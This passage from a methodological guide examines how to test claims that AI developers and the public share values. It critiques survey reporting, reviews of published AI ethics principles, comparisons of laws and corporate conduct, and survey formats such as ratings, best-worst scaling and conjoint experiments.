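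Some press accounts of the Stanford report also compared answers to different questions. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reported that 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and then that 56% of experts expected it to have a positive impact on the US. Both descriptions are accurate, but the figures aren't comparable, and the 10% comes from a separate Pew study. The German technology site Hardwareluxx wrote that only 10% of the public shared the experts' positive view, but the correct figure is 17%. The gap on that question is therefore 39 points rather than 46.

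PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* was more careful in one respect, because it gave the date of the survey and Pew's definition of an expert. But it compared the experts to people selling health tonics. That comparison is unfair because two thirds of the sample worked at universities, and 60% of those academics had little or no confidence in AI companies.

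Checking the original source also helps catch simple errors. In the highlights of Stanford HAI's chapter, experts forecast that AI will assist 80% of US work hours in 2030, but the figure in the body of the chapter is 18%.

### Where experts and the public come close

The questions about control and regulation are more relevant to values, because they are at least partly about what people want. The groups were only two points apart on each, but for several reasons this doesn't prove that they want the same things.

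The similarity between the public and experts depends on how the tester treats people who weren't sure. 26% of the public didn't know how much control they wanted, compared with 4% of experts. Among those who gave a definite answer, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control, a gap of 14 points. On regulation, 21% of the public and 16% of experts were unsure, and leaving them out widens the gap from two points to about seven. Leaving them out makes sense if "not sure" means that they have never thought about the matter, but not if it means that they are torn. The tester has to decide this before seeing the data. Either way, neither group reaches an 80% threshold on either question, so these answers could at most show similarity between the groups, not convergence.

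Answers to both questions also depend on more than preferences. Among the public, 59% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, compared with 46% of experts, so the two groups may want different amounts of control even though both want more. Answers to the regulation question depend on both how much regulation people think is needed and what they expect the government to do. Someone who wants only light rules could still worry that the government will not go far enough if she expects it to do nothing.

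Combining surveys makes comparisons between groups less reliable. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 survey across all 50 US states in which 41% of respondents said federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Comparing that 41% with the 56% of Pew's experts gives a gap of 15 points instead of two. Public opinion may have changed since 2024, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. To avoid guessing which, a tester should survey all the groups in the same period with the same questions and answer options.

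### Role and composition

A difference between developers and the public may be a *role effect*, meaning that it is connected with their role, for instance because people who build AI see its benefits firsthand. Or it may be a *composition effect*, which arises because developers are more often men or lean towards a different party.

Of Pew's experts, 74% were men and 21% were women. 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive impact on the US. *Weighting* shows what the result would be if the experts had the same gender mix as the public, which is roughly half and half:

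0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 36% = 49.5%.

The gap between experts and the public then falls from 39 points to about 33, so gender composition explains about six points of it. Composition can also hide a difference between roles, as it does on the question of control. Among experts, 67% of women and 54% of men wanted more control, so weighting women and men equally raises the experts' figure from 57% to about 61% and widens the gap with the public from two points to about six.

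Weighting the expert sample by gender would make each woman count about three and a half times as much as each man, so the result would depend heavily on about 210 women. An overall average from the roughly 960 experts who gave their gender as male or female would be only about as precise as one from 660 equally weighted experts.

*Matching* pairs each developer with a member of the public who has the same gender, age, education and politics, and compares the answers within pairs. It is easy to understand, but the tester has to discard developers for whom she can't find a match. This would be a problem with Pew's experts, 86% of whom had a postgraduate education. *Regression* estimates the influence of several characteristics at once. In a simple version,

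answer = a + b × developer + c × woman + d × Democrat + error,

where "answer" is 1 if the person agrees and 0 if not, and the other variables are 1 if the description applies. The coefficient *b* is the difference between developers and the public that remains after allowing for gender and party.

This equation assumes that the role makes the same difference to everyone, but in Pew's data it doesn't. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive impact on the US. The gap between experts and the public was 41 points among men and 24 among women. The tester can allow for this by adding a term for developers who are women or reporting the two gaps separately.

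None of these methods can adjust for a characteristic that the tester didn't record. Pew breaks down the public's answers by party but not the experts'. Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried that regulation would not go far enough. If most of the experts were Democrats, their 56% would be low for their party, and their apparent agreement with the public would hide a role effect. Pew's published figures are not enough to tell whether this is so.

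Whether to adjust the figures depends on the claim. If a company says that its developers want what loan applicants want, the unadjusted figures are the right ones, because the company's actual developers, with their actual gender mix, set the thresholds. Adjusted figures are needed to test the claim that two groups disagree because one builds AI and the other doesn't. But adjusted figures can't show whether building AI made people optimistic or whether optimists chose to build it. To find that out, the tester would have to follow the same people over time, for example by surveying students before and after they join AI companies.

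## Comparing published principles, laws and conduct

Companies, governments and research groups have published at least 200 sets of principles for AI, so a tester can compare institutions without interviewing anyone. Matching documents show that institutions publish the same norms, but a tester needs further evidence to show that they share the values behind the norms or act on them.

### How reviewers find "core" principles

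Most reviews of AI principles follow the same steps:

1. The reviewers collect documents, after deciding which issuers, languages and types of text to include.
2. They code each document by labelling the passages that express a principle, for example by filing "explainable" and "understandable" under transparency.
3. They count the documents in which each principle appears.
4. They choose a threshold, such as half of the documents, and call the principles above it "core".

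Jobin and colleagues identified 84 documents, which two researchers coded independently, according to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025). A year later, Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, sorted 116 documents into the same eleven categories for the Council of Europe. These are the numbers of documents in which each principle appeared:

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (of 84) | Ienca and Vayena (of 116) |
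|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
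| Dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

Both reviews report convergence on the first five principles, each of which appears in more than half of the documents. Beneficence missed that threshold by two documents in the first review and by one in the second. These margins are too small to show that institutions agree on privacy but not on doing good.

The two columns do not independently confirm each other. Ienca and Vayena wrote the earlier review with one co-author, then used its list of documents as one of their starting points and kept its categories.

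Those categories also differ in breadth. "Justice and fairness" covers more than a dozen terms, including equality, bias, accessibility and redress, while "dignity" covers only the word itself. A broad category will appear in more documents even if nobody cares about it more. Ienca and Vayena supplemented their reading with software that counted a theme as present if any of its terms occurred once. Since "protection" was one of the terms for non-maleficence, a sentence about data protection could have counted as a commitment to avoid harm.

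### What the counts leave out

Jobin and colleagues also examined how issuers used each principle. They found that issuers differed on what a principle means, why it matters, what it applies to and how to implement it.

Issuers differ in all of these ways on transparency. Some want developers to publish source code, while others want them to disclose a system's limitations or who is responsible for it. Issuers mostly present transparency as a way to reduce harm, but some want it for legal reasons, to build trust or to support democracy. Some apply it to the use of data and others to automated decisions. Data protection authorities and non-profits tend to propose audits, while companies tend to propose technical solutions.

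In the lending case, a bank could follow a company-style guideline by giving its engineers a tool that shows which inputs produced a score, and the rejected applicant might still learn nothing. Ienca and Vayena found that companies tended to treat transparency as only a matter of providing such tools, while governments and non-governmental organisations more often wanted institutions to inform the people whose data they use. Companies also tended to write about benefits to customers, while governments and academics tended to write about benefits to society or humanity.

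These observations come from reading the documents for themes, so they are less precise than the counts. One is hard to reconcile with Ienca and Vayena's own discussion, which attributes a preference for technical solutions to public bodies. But if the observations are roughly right, the 87% figure is evidence of agreement on endorsing transparency, not on what it means or how to apply it.

The counts also don't show how institutions rank their principles. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. An institution that publishes both fairness and privacy as principles is counted under each, even if it hasn't decided which should take priority when they conflict.

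### Why reviews disagree about the core

Other reviews from the same period produced different lists. Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 36 documents, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and grouped the principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values.

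Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 guidelines and singled out three principles: privacy, accountability and fairness. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, fitted 47 principles from six documents into the four principles of bioethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). They added a fifth, *explicability*, which requires that people can understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it. They did not use a frequency threshold.

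Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared these lists with the one from Jobin and colleagues and found that only justice and fairness was core in all four. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from labelling. Floridi and colleagues discuss privacy under non-maleficence and accountability under explicability, and Jobin and colleagues put accountability under responsibility. Privacy and accountability are also in all four lists if the contents of each category are counted.

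The threshold explains more of the difference. Hagendorff's three principles each appear in 17 of his 21 guidelines, or 81%. (Rudschies and colleagues give his figure as at least 90%.) Transparency, safety and the common good each appear in 15, and human oversight in 12. If Hagendorff had used the "more than half" rule, he would have had seven core principles, including transparency, instead of three.

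Hagendorff's 81% is the share of guidelines that contain each of the three principles, not the share that contain all three. Each principle appears in 17 of 21 documents, so all three could appear together in as few as nine. In his table, accountability and fairness appear together in 15. To claim that institutions share a set of principles, a tester has to count the documents that contain the whole set.

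Every document also counts equally, whatever its length. In Hagendorff's comparison, Microsoft's 75-word list counted for as much as the 108,092-word *Ethically Aligned Design* by the IEEE, an association of engineers. He ignored isolated mentions of a principle unless a guideline consisted entirely of brief mentions, so Microsoft could earn a mark with a single word, while the IEEE had to discuss the principle in at least a paragraph.

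A larger sample doesn't solve these problems. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines and identified 17 principles, according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025). Rudschies and colleagues found 49 principles in only 40 documents. The number of principles evidently depends more on how finely the reviewers divide them than on how many documents they read. The larger review does have two advantages. Its documents come from more than 30 countries, and the reviewers released their materials, according to *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024). A tester who dislikes the categories can therefore recode the documents.

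### Differences between companies, governments and experts

Counting how often a principle appears across all documents cannot show whether groups agree, for the same reason that pooled survey answers can't. Rudschies and colleagues therefore grouped their 40 documents by issuer. Public bodies issued 14, experts 14 and private companies 12. They chose English-language documents from 2016 to 2019 that they judged relevant, including corporate statements, policy papers and declarations. They counted a principle whether it appeared in a formal list or only in the running text, and reviewed every document twice.

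The table gives their main results, with the numbers of documents worked out from their percentages:

| Principle | Public (of 14) | Expert (of 14) | Private (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 14 (100%) | 13 (92.9%) | 11 (91.7%) |
| Privacy | 12 (85.7%) | 13 (92.9%) | 10 (83.3%) |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 13 (92.9%) | 11 (78.6%) | 9 (75%) |
| Explainability | 13 (92.9%) | 12 (85.7%) | 6 (50%) |
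| Accountability | 11 (78.6%) | 12 (85.7%) | 7 (58.3%) |
| Human and citizen rights | 11 (78.6%) | 9 (64.3%) | 5 (41.7%) |
| Freedom | 10 (71.4%) | 9 (64.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Democracy and rule of law | 10 (71.4%) | 6 (42.9%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| Sustainability | 8 (57.1%) | 5 (35.7%) | 2 (16.7%) |

(The paper prints 92.7% for transparency in private documents, but its overall figure of 95% implies 11 of 12.)

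If a tester applies the standard from the template for the lending claim, with a threshold of 80% and a margin of 10 points, transparency and privacy pass. Fairness, the only principle that Rudschies and colleagues found in all four core lists, fails because expert and private documents fall below the threshold.

Even the passing results are fragile, because each private-sector document counts for about 8 points. If one more company had left out privacy, privacy would have failed too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also summarises a review in which companies mentioned privacy much less than other issuers did.

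Broad categories can hide differences between groups. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability as part of transparency, which nearly every issuer supports. Rudschies and colleagues counted explainability separately and found it in almost all public documents but only half of the private ones.

#### Whether the differences could be chance

With so few documents, some differences between groups will arise by chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the observed one if issuer type made no difference.

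Consider freedom, which appears in 10 of the 14 public documents and none of the 12 private ones. If the 10 documents that mention freedom were scattered at random among all 26, the probability that every one of them would be public is

C(14,10) / C(26,10) = 1,001 / 5,311,735 ≈ 0.00019,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the equally unlikely or less likely splits in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.0002. It is hard to ascribe such a split to chance.

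The evidence for a difference on accountability is much weaker. Accountability appears in 12 of 14 expert documents and 7 of 12 private ones, a gap of 27 percentage points, but a gap this large would be fairly common even if experts and companies were equally likely to mention it (p ≈ 0.19).

For explainability, the comparison of public with private documents gives p ≈ 0.03, which meets the usual 0.05 standard. However, Rudschies and colleagues compare the groups on 15 principles, so chance alone could easily produce one such result. Dividing 0.05 by 15 gives a stricter standard of about 0.003. The result for freedom meets this standard, as does the one for democracy and the rule of law (p ≈ 0.002), but the result for explainability doesn't.

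These p-values are only illustrative, because the test assumes that chance determined which documents contained which principles, but Rudschies and colleagues selected the documents by judgement. If they happened to pick companies that write short lists, the p-values would not show it.

#### What the gap on freedom means

Human rights include freedom, and 11 of 14 public documents mention human rights, compared with 5 of 12 private ones. On this measure, p rises to about 0.11. So the most striking difference in the study depends on whether the coder requires an explicit mention of freedom or accepts a broader commitment that includes it.

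Rudschies and colleagues reasonably reply that privacy is also a human right, yet most companies list it separately, so they could do the same for freedom. Public bodies and experts usually mention both human rights and freedom. The pattern suggests that companies emphasise different things from these groups, but it does not show that they think freedom is unimportant.

The gap also affects which principles count as core. Freedom appears in 19 of the 28 public and expert documents (68%) but in none of the 12 private ones, so its share of all 40 is 47.5%, just below a majority. If the researchers had included only nine of the private documents, the share would have been 51%. A principle can therefore gain or lose "core" status depending on how many private documents the reviewers include.

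Rudschies and colleagues rightly conclude that how often a principle is mentioned is a poor guide to its ethical importance. However, their own evidence is also about frequency, so it can show that companies mention fewer principles than governments do, but not how strongly either group holds them.

### Silence, copying and missing authors

An institution may leave out a principle because it rejects it, takes it for granted, or has covered it elsewhere. Hagendorff found no discussion of safety in IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, but did find safety in the tenets of the Partnership on AI, to which IBM belonged. Treating the omission as a rejection would therefore have misjudged what IBM was willing to endorse.

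A tester can reduce this problem by collecting all of an institution's relevant documents, not just the one with "AI ethics" in the title, and by asking the institution directly. A document should count as opposing a principle only if it argues against the principle or gives something else priority over it.

When documents copy from one another, their agreement looks more independent than it is. AI4People, the initiative behind the framework by Floridi and colleagues, states that the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted the framework in 2019. Reviews by Hagendorff and by Jobin and colleagues both count the framework and the expert group's text. Jobin and colleagues also count all six documents that Floridi and colleagues combined to make the framework. If the expert group did adopt it, eight of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' review are linked by copying.

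An institution may copy a text because it agrees with it, so copies are still some evidence of convergence, but eight related documents are weaker evidence than eight written separately. One remedy is to count families of related documents as well as individual documents. Hagendorff's sample includes three reports by the AI Now Institute and two editions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. If each series counts once, fairness appears in 14 of 18 families (78%), compared with 17 of 21 documents (81%). The correction is small here, but it could be much larger in a sample of national strategies that borrow from one another.

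The most serious gap is that the people AI affects don't write such documents. Jobin and colleagues' sample includes 19 documents from companies and 18 from governmental agencies, but only one from a federation of unions and seven from non-profit organisations. Loan applicants, for example, have no guideline of their own. A consumer group may speak for them, but the tester would need evidence that it represents what they want.

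Users are missing for the same reason, and the groups that do publish only roughly match those in the claim. "Public bodies" include parliaments and research ministries as well as regulators. A company's principles may reflect the views of its lawyers more than those of its engineers. Jobin and colleagues also found no documents from individual African or South American countries. Surveys that take their list of values from these guidelines have the same gaps.

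### Principles that are already law

Laws are a useful check on governments' published principles, because a legislature that makes a norm binding has to decide who must do what. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) offers a coding sheet for comparing laws with voluntary guidance. For each of eight principles, including fairness and privacy, the coder records whether it is present, how often it appears and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how deeply it is discussed. The coder also notes whether the document is binding, defines its principles and provides concrete ways to implement them. The paper doesn't use the number of mentions to measure importance, and a tester shouldn't either, since a legal text may repeat "safety" fifty times as part of a defined term.

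Collections of AI laws can leave out important laws that apply to AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents by how extensively they cover 24 kinds of risk. The archive those documents come from typically excludes general laws that merely have implications for AI. A general ban on discrimination in lending could therefore be missing, even though it binds a bank that uses an algorithm. A tester who relied on the archive might conclude that the law neglects fairness in lending.

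The scores also measure how much a document discusses a risk, not what it requires. A law with one strict sentence on discrimination could score lower than a strategy paper with three vague paragraphs on the subject. The archive also contains proposed laws, which show what their sponsors wanted but not what the legislature accepted.

Laws also affect what can be inferred from companies' principles. Rudschies and colleagues found that companies tend to name principles for which technical solutions or legislation already exist, such as privacy, non-discrimination and safety. They quote the French data protection authority's observation that corporate ethics often merely restates legal standards. If the law already forbids a bank to discriminate, the bank's promise not to do so is weak evidence of its values. The promise would be stronger evidence if the bank had made it before the law passed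 or if it went further than the law requires.

For each principle, the tester should record what the law required of the issuer when the document came out. Some of the apparent agreement between companies and regulators may turn out to be legal compliance, in which case the documents can't show whether the companies agree with the law.

### Comparing words with conduct

Hagendorff asks whether ethics guidelines affect decisions in AI development, and answers "No, most often not". He describes his perspective as theoretical, and his answer rests on an argument about weak incentives rather than a measurement of what companies did. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* also says there is little evidence that the guidelines have meaningfully changed how developers design AI, but it cites a 2019 paper by Mittelstadt, and a lack of evidence then is not good evidence about what developers do now.

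A company could be sincere about guidelines that had no effect, since cost or competition may stop it from acting on them. Testing a company's priorities requires records of what it did when a principle became expensive to follow. Such records include responses to government consultations, lobbying records and joint statements.

#### Consultation responses

When a government consults on a proposed rule, companies, civil society groups and members of the public all respond to the same proposal. This makes the responses easier to compare than ethics guidelines, which institutions write at different times for different purposes.

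Suppose a banking supervisor proposes that lenders tell every rejected applicant the reasons for the decision and the score needed for approval. A bank whose principles include transparency supports giving reasons but opposes revealing the score, because applicants could manipulate their data. A consumer group that also endorses transparency wants lenders to disclose both. The bank shares that value but ranks it below preventing fraud, at least in this case.

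A bank that cites fraud as its reason for not disclosing its model may just want to keep the model secret from competitors. The tester can look at what the bank says about rules that bind others. If it wants credit bureaus to reveal how they calculate the scores it buys from them, but refuses to reveal how it calculates its own, self-interest is the more likely explanation. If it opposes disclosure in both cases, its concern about fraud is more credible, though it may also fear setting a precedent.

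People who respond to consultations are not a random sample of the public, and campaigns can produce thousands of identical letters. The tester should use the responses to find out which positions people take and why, and use surveys to estimate how many people hold them.

#### Lobbying

Lobbying on a bill shows what an organisation is prepared to spend money on. A bank might publicly support fairness in lending while asking legislators to delete a clause that lets rejected applicants sue. That would show that it objects to this way of enforcing fairness, but not necessarily to fairness itself. It might prefer inspections by the banking regulator, so the tester should check whether it proposed them or opposed every means of enforcement.

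Support for a bill can be just as ambiguous. A large bank may welcome compulsory audits because it can afford them and its smaller rivals can't. An organisation's position is most informative when it runs against the organisation's interest, such as support for a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors. Rawls's test of a truce is also useful here. If the bill fails, we can check whether the bank still does what it said it supported.

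Lobbying disclosures often give the bill and the amount spent but not the position taken, so the tester also needs letters, testimony and proposed amendments. If a trade association did the lobbying, its position may be a compromise that some members dislike. The reviews don't always clearly separate lobbying from ethics. Both Jobin and colleagues and Hagendorff include the *AI Policy Principles* of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members have an interest in AI policy.

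Companies, regulators and experts can all benefit from the principles they support. Rudschies and colleagues suggest that companies may choose principles that suit them, and argue that such principles could not be called ethical. But regulators also gain powers from rules on accountability, and Hagendorff's categories include calls for more research funding, which would benefit the experts who make them. People may still believe in a principle that serves their interests, but their support for it is weaker evidence that they value it.

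#### Joint statements by rivals

When rival companies sign the same principles, they agree at least on the wording. When Hagendorff compared the guidelines in 2019, the members of the Partnership on AI included Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Facebook, Google, IBM and Intel, and its tenets covered privacy, accountability, fairness and safety. They also committed members to making AI "benefit and empower as many people as possible". This commitment doesn't specify what counts as a benefit or who should go without if not everyone can have it, so companies with quite different priorities could all sign it.

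Hagendorff thinks companies highlight their membership of such associations to deflect calls for regulation. Ienca and Vayena warn that companies may promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules. These motives are plausible, but a tester can't confirm them from the joint text alone and would need to check whether members cited the tenets when opposing a law.

A joint statement can also reveal a value that conduct doesn't show. Suppose two banks would each like to stop using an intrusive kind of data but fear losing customers to the other. Both keep using it, so an observer concludes that neither cares about privacy. If they then jointly ask the supervisor to ban it for everyone, their earlier conduct looks more like the result of competition. The request is weaker evidence if the ban would hurt a third bank much more than it hurts them, since they may want it for that advantage.

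## Asking people to rate, choose and trade off values

Loan applicants don't publish guidelines, so testers have to ask them what they value, and ask developers, users and regulators the same questions. The format of the questions can change the result. In the main study comparing AI developers with the public, developers were more likely to pick fairness as one of their most important values, but rated it as less important than the public did.

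### Ratings, short lists and rankings

The simplest format is a *rating*, in which respondents say how important a value is, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Ratings can test endorsement, but the answers bunch at the top of the scale because respondents can rate every value highly without giving anything up. Someone who would give up a little accuracy for privacy and someone who would give up almost anything for it may both answer "extremely important".

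Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to rate possible AI regulations from 1 to 7 and to choose between two at a time. In both formats, people favoured regulations that put safety before innovation. But even the less popular kinds of regulation had average ratings above the midpoint, so a researcher who had asked only for ratings of innovation-first rules would have reported that people support them.

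Researchers can instead ask respondents to *pick the top few*, for example five values out of 12. This stops people from choosing everything and gives a crude ranking, but it doesn't show the order of the five or how close the sixth came. Someone who picks at random will include any given value 5/12 (42%) of the time, so if 42% of a group picks a value, that is no more than chance would produce. Because everyone picks exactly five, developers who pick fairness more often than the public must pick some other value less often, even if they care about that value as much as the public does.

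In a *full ranking*, the respondent puts every value in order, which measures priorities directly. This works well for four values, but ranking 12 involves 66 pairwise comparisons, and few people have an opinion on all of them. The top and bottom places may be meaningful while the middle is close to random.

*Best-worst scaling* makes the task easier. The respondent sees a few values at a time and says which is most important and which is least. With four values on the screen, these two answers settle five of the six possible pairs. Twelve sets of four are enough to show each of 12 values four times. The simplest score for a value is

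(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown.

In best-worst scaling, if an applicant sees privacy four times and chooses it as most important twice and least important once, its score is 0.25. Just Capital, an organisation that surveys Americans about corporate behaviour, used this format in March 2026 to measure how 2,012 US adults weight AI-related issues. Vo, Woode and Chen, in *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling*, used it to ask the Australian public about 20 attributes of AI in healthcare. They repeated the survey after six months to test whether the answers were stable.

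Picks, rankings and best-worst scores measure only the relative importance of values. A group that cares deeply about every value can produce the same results as a group that cares about none, so a tester who uses one of these formats also needs ratings.

### Trade-offs, conjoint experiments and cases

In a *trade-off question*, the respondent has to give up some of one value to get more of another. For example, a tester could ask whether a bank should accept a lending algorithm that is five percentage points less accurate if it never uses data on what applicants buy. The question needs to state the size of the loss. Mourali and colleagues found that people's choices depend heavily on that size, so two people who imagine different losses can give opposite answers without disagreeing. Respondents may also reject the premise that they have to choose, as a developer might who thinks better engineering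 would deliver both privacy and accuracy.

In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents judge whole systems or policies that differ in several features at once, and the researcher calculates how much each feature contributes to the judgements. In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) showed 1,099 Germans eight versions of an AI system for detecting tax fraud. Each version had a tick or a cross for each of seven principles, and respondents rated it from 1 to 7. The researchers chose this design because they expected people to rate every principle highly if asked about each one separately.

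Other conjoint experiments ask people to choose between two options. The researcher usually assumes that each option has a total attractiveness *V*, which is the sum of the coefficients of its features, and that people choose the first option with probability

P₁ = e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂).

If the two options are equally attractive, the probability is 50%. The researcher then finds the coefficients that best fit the choices people made.

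Conjoint experiments can test how people rank values, and they can test trade-offs if the features come in amounts, such as 80% or 90% accuracy. If privacy is marked only with a tick, the respondent doesn't know how much privacy she is getting, so researchers can't tell from her answers how much accuracy she would give up for it. The format also makes it tempting to report only averages, which can hide groups with quite different priorities.

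In a *case judgement*, people say what should happen in a concrete situation, or whether a particular use of AI is acceptable. This tests how they apply their values, but a verdict alone doesn't show the values and factual assumptions behind it. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues therefore collected people's reasoning as well as their verdicts on whether uses of AI were acceptable.

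### One value in four formats

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues asked about privacy in three formats. The table below covers both that study and the conjoint experiment by Kieslich and colleagues. "Practitioners" are people who work on AI or machine learning, so they roughly correspond to developers.

| Format | What the respondent has to answer | Result |
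|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How important is it that the system respects people's privacy?" | Practitioners rated privacy lower than the public, by about a third of a step on a five-point scale |
| Top five | Which five of these 12 values are most important for AI systems? | Over 60% of the public picked privacy |
| Trade-off | Collecting less sensitive data may make a system's predictions less accurate. Should its developers prioritise privacy or performance? | The public, crowdworkers and practitioners all tended to choose privacy |
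| Conjoint | How much do you like a tax fraud system with this combination of ticks and crosses? | A tick for privacy raised the rating by 0.66 points out of 7, the same as fairness and less than accountability (0.80) |

The rating supports the claim that practitioners care less about privacy than the public does, while the trade-off supports the claim that both groups put privacy first. These claims are compatible, but either result alone would leave a reader with a very different impression. The studies also described "privacy" differently. The US respondents read that it involves collecting little sensitive data and asking for consent, while the German respondents read that the tax authority would use only the necessary data and for no other purpose.

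### The study by Jakesch and colleagues

Jakesch and colleagues surveyed three groups in the US. The first was 743 people recruited by the research firm Qualtrics to match the census on gender, age, race, region and household income. The second was 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling the data that AI systems learn from. The third was 175 practitioners who volunteered, 156 through an open call on Twitter and 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company.

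The study excluded anyone who failed more than one of four comprehension checks, which left samples of 516, 607 and 140. This removed 31% of the public sample but only 20% of each of the others. The remaining 516 members of the public may no longer match the census, since those who failed probably differed from those who passed. The practitioner sample has a worse problem, because people who respond to a tweet about responsible AI are likely to be more interested in it than their colleagues.

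The survey had three tasks:

1. Respondents picked the five most important values for AI systems in general from a list of 12. The list came mostly from published ethics guidelines, which could itself affect the result.
2. They rated seven of the values, each in one of four scenarios: a clinic that predicts disease, a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay loans, a company that targets advertisements, and a streaming service that recommends films.
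3. They said which value developers should prioritise in five conflicts, such as privacy against performance.

The order of the scenarios, values and conflicts varied at random, as did the order of the two values within each conflict.

#### Picking five values

Safety was among the top five values for 76% of the public, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered much like the public. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

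Jakesch and colleagues conclude from results like these that practitioners have different priorities from the public. But *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025), which compares language models' answers with the published figures, implies that both groups had safety, privacy, accountability and transparency among their five most popular values. The remaining value was performance for the public and fairness for practitioners. A company could therefore accurately report that its engineers and the public share four of their top five values.

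#### Rating values in context

Practitioners rated most values lower than the public did. The table gives the differences after adjusting for scenario, gender, ethnicity, politics and several other characteristics. The ratings appear to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale is 0.25. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Value | Practitioners compared with public | Crowdworkers compared with public | Streaming compared with bank |
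|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | −0.10* | −0.05* | −0.18* |
| Transparency | −0.09* | −0.032* | −0.16* |
| Privacy | −0.08* | 0.005 | −0.08* |
| Safety | −0.057* | −0.020 | −0.09* |
| Fairness | −0.057* | −0.06* | −0.18* |
| Performance | −0.052 | 0.002 | −0.12* |
| Autonomy | 0.005 | −0.041* | −0.036 |

Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did but rated it lower. These results can be consistent, because practitioners gave lower ratings in general. Fairness could be near the top of their own list and still score lower than it did with the public. Respondents also picked values for AI in general but rated them for a particular system, so the tasks differed in more than format.

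Practitioners and the public differ by less than half a step on every rating. The scenario mattered more than the group. Changing the scenario from a bank to a streaming service lowered the rating of fairness about three times as much as moving from the public to practitioners. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a survey in Japan by Ikkatai and colleagues, which similarly found that concern about eight ethical themes changed with the scenario. A tester who asked developers about streaming and loan applicants about lending would find a large gap in values, mostly because the two groups were asked about different scenarios.

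#### Choosing between values

When values conflicted, the three groups mostly agreed on which to put first. They put safety before autonomy and transparency, and majorities put privacy before performance and fairness. The exception was the choice between fairness and performance, on which the public split almost evenly.

The study's text and its regression table are inconsistent about this exception. According to the text, crowdworkers were less likely than the public to prioritise performance, and practitioners were more likely to prioritise fairness. But a positive coefficient in the table means a preference for performance, and the coefficient for crowdworkers is +0.152 and highly significant.

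Two coefficients make the direction of the scale clear. The one for the clinic is +0.378, and the text says people preferred performance there. The one for liberal politics is −0.226, and the text says liberals preferred fairness. Adjusting for other characteristics could in principle reverse the difference between crowdworkers and the public, but this is unlikely because the two groups had very similar politics. Either the sentence or the coefficient for crowdworkers is probably wrong, so the study isn't a reliable source on how crowdworkers handle this conflict unless the data are checked.

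The coefficient for practitioners is −0.091, which points towards fairness, as the text says, but isn't statistically significant. Practitioners did not differ significantly from the public on any of the five conflicts, but 140 practitioners are too few to rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers gives a 95% interval from about −0.22 to +0.04. A difference at the lower end would be more than half as large as the effect of moving from the bank to the clinic.

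The trade-off questions also have the flaw described earlier. Respondents were told that ensuring fairness "may" make predictions less accurate, but not by how much. The even split among the public could reflect two groups with different values, or people with similar values who imagined different losses of accuracy.

#### How much composition explains

Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the public sample, while Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Women and Black respondents gave higher ratings to most values. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that these differences in gender and race explain about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%), which explains about 27% of the difference in how the two samples evaluated fairness.

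Most of both gaps therefore remains after these adjustments. What remains could come from working on AI, from characteristics the survey didn't record, or from the way the practitioners volunteered. Personal experience of discrimination explains little. People who reported it were more likely to put fairness before privacy, but they didn't rate fairness higher than others did or put it before performance more often.

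#### Two readings of one study

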